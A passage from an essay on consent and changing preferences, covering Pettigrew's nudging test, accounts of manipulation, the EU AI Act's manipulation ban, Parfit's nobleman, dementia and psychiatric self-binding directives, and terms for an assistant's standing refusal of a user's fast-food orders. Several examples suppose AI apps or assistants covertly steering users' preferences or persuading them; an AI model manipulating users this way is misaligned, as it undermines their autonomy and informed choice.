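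In 2019 L. A. Paul and Sunstein raised a more basic difficulty, about choices that change what people value. Suppose a man prefers to stay childless, but his government nudges him into adopting. He comes to love the child so much that he is glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, even though the government steered him towards an aim he didn't have, knowing he would acquire it. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, call the test indeterminate for such choices, since people may be happy whichever option they choose. They think measures of welfare might resolve some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether the lives are comparable.

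Asking the man both before and after doesn't fix the problem. Pettigrew (2022) uses two sets of numbers in *Nudging for changing selves* to show why.

| | Being a parent | Staying childless |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 8 | 12 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 128 | 4 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 128 | 120 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 12 | 8 |

The unhappy parent prefers having a child at both times, so a nudge towards adoption would count as consented to. But the nudge would give him a life that he values at 12, when he could have kept one that he values at 120.

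Pettigrew therefore has the man judge by an average over his selves, with the weights discussed earlier. The nudge is legitimate only if this average favours it both before and after. If the man gives his present self three quarters of the weight beforehand, the unhappy parent's life as a parent scores

¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99

This is less than 120, so the government may not nudge him. The happy parent's life as a parent scores

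¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38

This is more than 12, so the government may nudge him, provided that he also favours it afterwards, as he will.

The second result is awkward because the happy parent was the case that made the original test look wrong. The average favours adoption because the changed self rates the result so highly, and it can favour hypnotising a woman into loving her dull job for the same reason. In the adoption case, any weight above one thirtieth on the parent's later self would be enough.

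Pettigrew proposes two safeguards. First, a person can give little weight to a later self whose values seem alien to them, and none to one whose values they find abhorrent. Second, if the person has never settled these weights, anyone nudging them needs strong evidence of how they would settle them. His reason is that a government should not use its power to shape what its citizens want, just as it should not put party propaganda into schools. He suggests that the same may apply to anyone with very significant power over someone's life. That would plausibly include the maker of an AI assistant that a person consults about everything.

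Pettigrew asks whether the person is glad that somebody nudged her, as well as whether she is glad of her choice. A woman may be pleased with her larger pension and still resent the nudge, because she wanted to make her own mistakes. If she and the nudger disagree about how much it is rational to discount the future, Pettigrew would nearly always go by her view.

### Education, therapy and covert persuasion

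Neither test looks directly at how a person came to change, and that causes trouble in familiar cases.

| Case | Glad afterwards | Better by the average, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A school teaches a girl who dislikes books to love reading | Yes | Yes, if her later selves get enough weight |
| A sect's school teaches a girl to love the sect | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| A therapist cures a fear of flying at the patient's request | Yes | Yes |
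| An app secretly leads a user to prefer it to her friends | Yes | Yes, if the new preference is strong enough |

Pettigrew's test can indirectly take account of how a preference was changed. The outcomes in his theory are whole histories, so a user could give a low score to any history in which an app tricked her. But this works only if she minds being tricked, and the trick may stop her from minding. In an example from Pettigrew's work on autonomy, a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a man adopt. When he later learns what it did, he says he is happy it did.

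The therapy case is the easiest, because the patient chose the change before it began. She agreed only to lose her fear of flying, so her consent wouldn't cover the therapist using the sessions to turn her against her husband, even if she ended up glad of that too. Schoolchildren are too young to consent to their education, so it has to be justified by what it enables them to do later. That includes rejecting what their teachers told them, which a good school makes easier and a sect tries to make harder.

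In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle offered one account of what is wrong with the bad cases. In his view, a manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator himself regards as ideal. Iago manipulates Othello by warning him of an affair and making him jealous, knowing that he has no grounds for jealousy. A friend who wrongly believed the same warning and passed it on would not be manipulating him. The account fits our judgements of people quite well, but it is hard to apply to a recommender system, which may have no view about what anyone ought to feel. It also implies that the sect's teachers are not manipulators if they believe what they teach.

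For Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), manipulation is instead a hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. An app that detects when a teenager feels lonely and picks that moment to advertise would count, whether or not its makers had any ideal in mind. But their account misses open pressure that Noggle could count as manipulation. A son whose mother openly makes him feel guilty about moving abroad may be unable to resist, even though he knows exactly what she is doing.

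Both accounts cover bad influence in more detail than good change. Nora Ammann's essays on the "value change problem" (2023) cover both. People's values develop through reflection, experience and other people, and Ammann argues that some of this change is legitimate and some is not. An AI system could therefore do harm by causing illegitimate change, or by preventing legitimate change, as when an assistant keeps serving the tastes a person had at 20. Ammann draws on Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, in which someone works towards valuing a thing she cannot yet fully appreciate. For example, a student who takes a classical music class in the hope of coming to love the music is taking an active part in acquiring that love.

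On Ammann's view, legitimacy comes in degrees and depends on how far the person can shape, examine and correct the process. That explains why the music class differs from an app that plays her more and more symphonies without telling her why, even though both may leave her with the same taste. But the view gives no threshold for legitimacy. People don't examine most of the influences on them, and someone who spends every evening with friends who love opera probably doesn't notice her taste changing. Such influence seems harmless largely because she can leave, has other friends, and is not the target of a system that measures its effect on her and adjusts.

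### What European law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits some kinds of manipulation by AI. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which date from February 2025, four conditions have to hold together:

- Somebody places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
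- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
- The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The rule can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. The guidelines mention systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data, or because such techniques earn good ratings from people during training. The rule doesn't cover incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

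The rule protects decisions directly, and preferences only when changing them leads to a distorted and harmful decision. The guidelines mention influence on a person's "value- and opinion-formation" when explaining what makes a technique subliminal, but the other conditions still apply. The rule may therefore not cover the app that leads a woman to prefer it to her friends, since she may know what she is choosing each evening and a regulator might find no significant harm. The case against the assistant that soothes Alice would be stronger if it told her falsehoods about her cholesterol and she became ill.

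*Chapter II*, a summary on an independent website about the Act, states that consent never makes a prohibited practice lawful. But the Act's preamble says the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment, and gives the patient's explicit consent as an example of what makes it lawful. So consent can help keep a therapy outside the ban, but it can't excuse a practice that meets all four conditions.

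The EU amended the Act in July 2026, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), but the amendment does not appear to have changed this prohibition. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) records that most of the member states present at a consultation saw no need yet to revise the list of prohibited practices. They had little experience to judge by, since the enforcement rules were due to apply only from 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It is not yet known how regulators will treat a slow change in preferences that nobody complains about.

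### The Russian nobleman

Consent in advance avoids the main weakness of approval afterwards, because the person gives it before anyone has changed her. But she may have changed by the time others act on it.

Parfit's best-known example is a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will automatically give the land away unless he revokes it with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as dead and of the man who is asking as a corrupted later self.

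In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Normally, someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit thinks the wife might reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that her middle-aged husband cannot release her on his behalf. Someone who believes there has only ever been one husband will say that he can. Most readers side with the young man partly because they approve of giving land to peasants. If a young miser instead bound himself against later generosity, his wife's promise would seem much easier to break.

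Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, gives the later self more protection. She starts from Joel Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future, which their parents can violate by closing off important options before the children grow up. A person's present self has similar power over her later self, who can't yet defend herself. Viganò concludes that a present self may follow her own plans as long as she preserves what a later self would need to pursue any plans at all, such as health, education and an income. A girl who wants to become a professional athlete may train hard, but she should also keep up her schooling.

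Viganò also thinks that a woman may abandon her earlier self's plan if her core principles have changed, because carrying it out would mean living by somebody else's principles. Otherwise, she would have no good reason to abandon it. The nobleman asked his wife to ignore him if he lost his ideals, but according to Viganò, losing them is what would entitle him to be heard.

For Pettigrew, the underlying problem is whether autonomy belongs to each temporary self or to the whole person. Binding a later self takes away some of its autonomy if each self has its own, but if autonomy belongs to the whole person, binding can be one of the ways she directs her life. He also warns against letting plans bind people unconditionally, because someone who had made a plan for her whole life would then never be free to act on a new preference.

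### The contented patient

The nobleman can argue with his wife about what he signed, but a patient with dementia may no longer understand what she signed. Ronald Dworkin discussed such a case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Margo was a real woman with Alzheimer's disease, and a medical student who visited her described her as one of the happiest people he had known. She enjoyed her sandwiches and held mystery novels that she could no longer follow. Dworkin asks us to imagine that before her illness she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening disease if she became demented. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

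Dworkin thought that respect for Margo's autonomy requires doctors to follow the directive. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo can no longer form opinions about her life as a whole, so her last ones still stand, including her opinion that years of dementia would spoil it.

Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that people who sign such documents often know little about what dementia will be like for them. They may expect misery and turn out to be content. She also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a coherent shape. Above all, Dresser thought that the woman with dementia has an interest in going on with a life she enjoys, and that doctors and the law should protect that interest.

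In 1999 Agnieszka Jaworska questioned whether patients like Margo have lost their critical interests. She argued that someone can value things without being able to consider her life as a whole. One man with Alzheimer's was eager to help with a psychologist's research because he regarded it as real scientific work, and he looked down on the games his day centre used to fill the time. He wanted to do something worthwhile, not just to be entertained. Jaworska thinks carers should follow any such values a patient still has and help the patient act on them. Her argument doesn't cover a patient who feels pleasure but no longer values anything, so for that patient the choice is still between Dworkin's view and Dresser's.

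Margo never withdrew her directive, but she also never clearly agreed to have doctors disregard her later contentment. If she had written that doctors should let her die even if she seemed happy, Dresser's point about ignorance would be weaker, but the one about the present patient's interests would be just as strong. Following the directive would also leave no later self to benefit, so it would serve only what the earlier Margo wanted for her life.

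### Psychiatric self-binding directives

Bipolar disorder gives rise to a form of advance consent that is easier to defend, because the patient usually recovers. During a manic episode, someone may spend her savings, stop sleeping and refuse treatment because she feels wonderful. While she is well, she can write a self-binding directive, which asks doctors to admit or treat her in the next episode even if she objects. (Another name is "Ulysses contract", after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely.)

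Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008, and an act on compulsory mental health care has governed them since 2020. The patient must be at least 16 and able to judge her own interests. She writes the directive with the clinician responsible for her care. It describes the circumstances in which compulsory care should begin and end, what care she wants and how long it may last. An independent doctor must confirm that she is competent to decide. When the circumstances arise, a court must still authorise the care, so her consent is checked again before anyone relies on it.

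Few patients in the Netherlands have used the option. In interviews that Matthé Scholten and colleagues published in 2023, Dutch patients and professionals saw advantages such as earlier treatment, but said that many people don't know about the directives and get little help writing them.

Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed written answers from 565 people in Britain with bipolar disorder and found that 82% endorsed self-binding directives. Of those, 89% said their main reason was that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. However, the respondents chose to take part in the survey, and most had never used such a directive.

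Researchers have better evidence about the effects of psychiatric advance directives in general. In a French trial by Aurélie Tinland and colleagues (2022), people with serious mental illness wrote directives with help from a peer who had been ill too. Over the following year, 27% of them had a compulsory admission, compared with 40% of the control group. But the usual directive states a patient's wishes about a crisis and does not ask doctors to overrule her. No trial seems to have isolated the effect of a self-binding clause, which does ask for this.

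When a patient has left no directive, psychiatrists have sometimes justified compulsory treatment by the gratitude they expect from the patient afterwards. In 1975 Alan Stone defended such treatment partly by arguing that patients would later be thankful for it, an argument that became known as the "thank-you theory". Stefan Priebe and colleagues (2009) interviewed English patients a year after a compulsory admission, and only 40% thought it had been justified. Many had dropped out by then, so the true share is uncertain, but doctors can't assume that a patient who objects will later thank them.

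If a woman requested treatment in her directive and approves of it afterwards, her approval means more than final Alice's, because the treatment has brought her back to values she recorded before it began. It also matters that she named the signs of an episode herself, such as three nights without sleep, because her doctors then don't have to treat every surprising new wish as a symptom. A wish to leave her job, for example, may be a symptom of mania or a sensible change of mind.

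### Terms for Alice's instruction

Alice's original instruction resembles the nobleman's document more than a good psychiatric directive. It covers any future request for unhealthy food, has no end date and provides no way out. She gave it freely, but it is doubtful that she was agreeing to let a program overrule her for the rest of her life. Suppose she had written this instead:

- Until the end of June, do not order fast food for me in the evening.
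- If I ask you to drop this rule, wait 24 hours and ask me again after I have eaten. If I still want to drop it, do so.
- Drop it at once if I tell you that my doctor has changed her advice.
- Do not try to persuade me to keep the rule or to give it up.

The limited scope makes it clear that she foresaw the request the assistant will refuse. With an expiry date, she has to renew her consent, so a preference she lost months ago cannot bind her indefinitely.

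The delay means the assistant doesn't have to guess why Alice changed her mind. If she wants the burger only because it is close, the wish will have passed by the next day. The delay must be longer if her preference reverses further in advance. In the earlier example with rewards of 50 and 100, the switch came five days before the smaller reward, so a delay of more than five days would have been enough. If Alice has come to care less about her health, she has to follow her old preference for one more dinner. The assistant asks the second question after a meal because hungry people also overestimate how much they will want a burger tomorrow.

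On these terms, Alice has consented to the refusal about as clearly as anyone can in advance. Refusing also restricts her very little, since she can still walk to the restaurant. To freeze her bank card or tell the restaurant to turn her away, the assistant would need much more explicit permission and probably an outside check, like the Dutch court.

Someone who thinks authority belongs to whichever self is present will still object that tonight's Alice never agreed to wait 24 hours, and that another self imposed the delay on her. No wording of the terms can answer this objection, because it denies that the earlier Alice had the right to set any. The nobleman would take the opposite view, that even a calm revocation after a meal might come from a later Alice who has lost sight of what mattered. The terms let the later Alice's decision stand, as Viganò would. Carroll and colleagues observe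 that people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without settling these questions, and are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants could too.

The ban on persuasion is the hardest term to check. If Alice drops the rule in May, she may have thought it over, or the assistant may have spent April telling her not to worry so much. She would give the same answer after dinner in both cases. Someone would have to read the April conversations to tell which happened, and even then might disagree with Alice about whether the assistant had comforted her or tried to persuade her.
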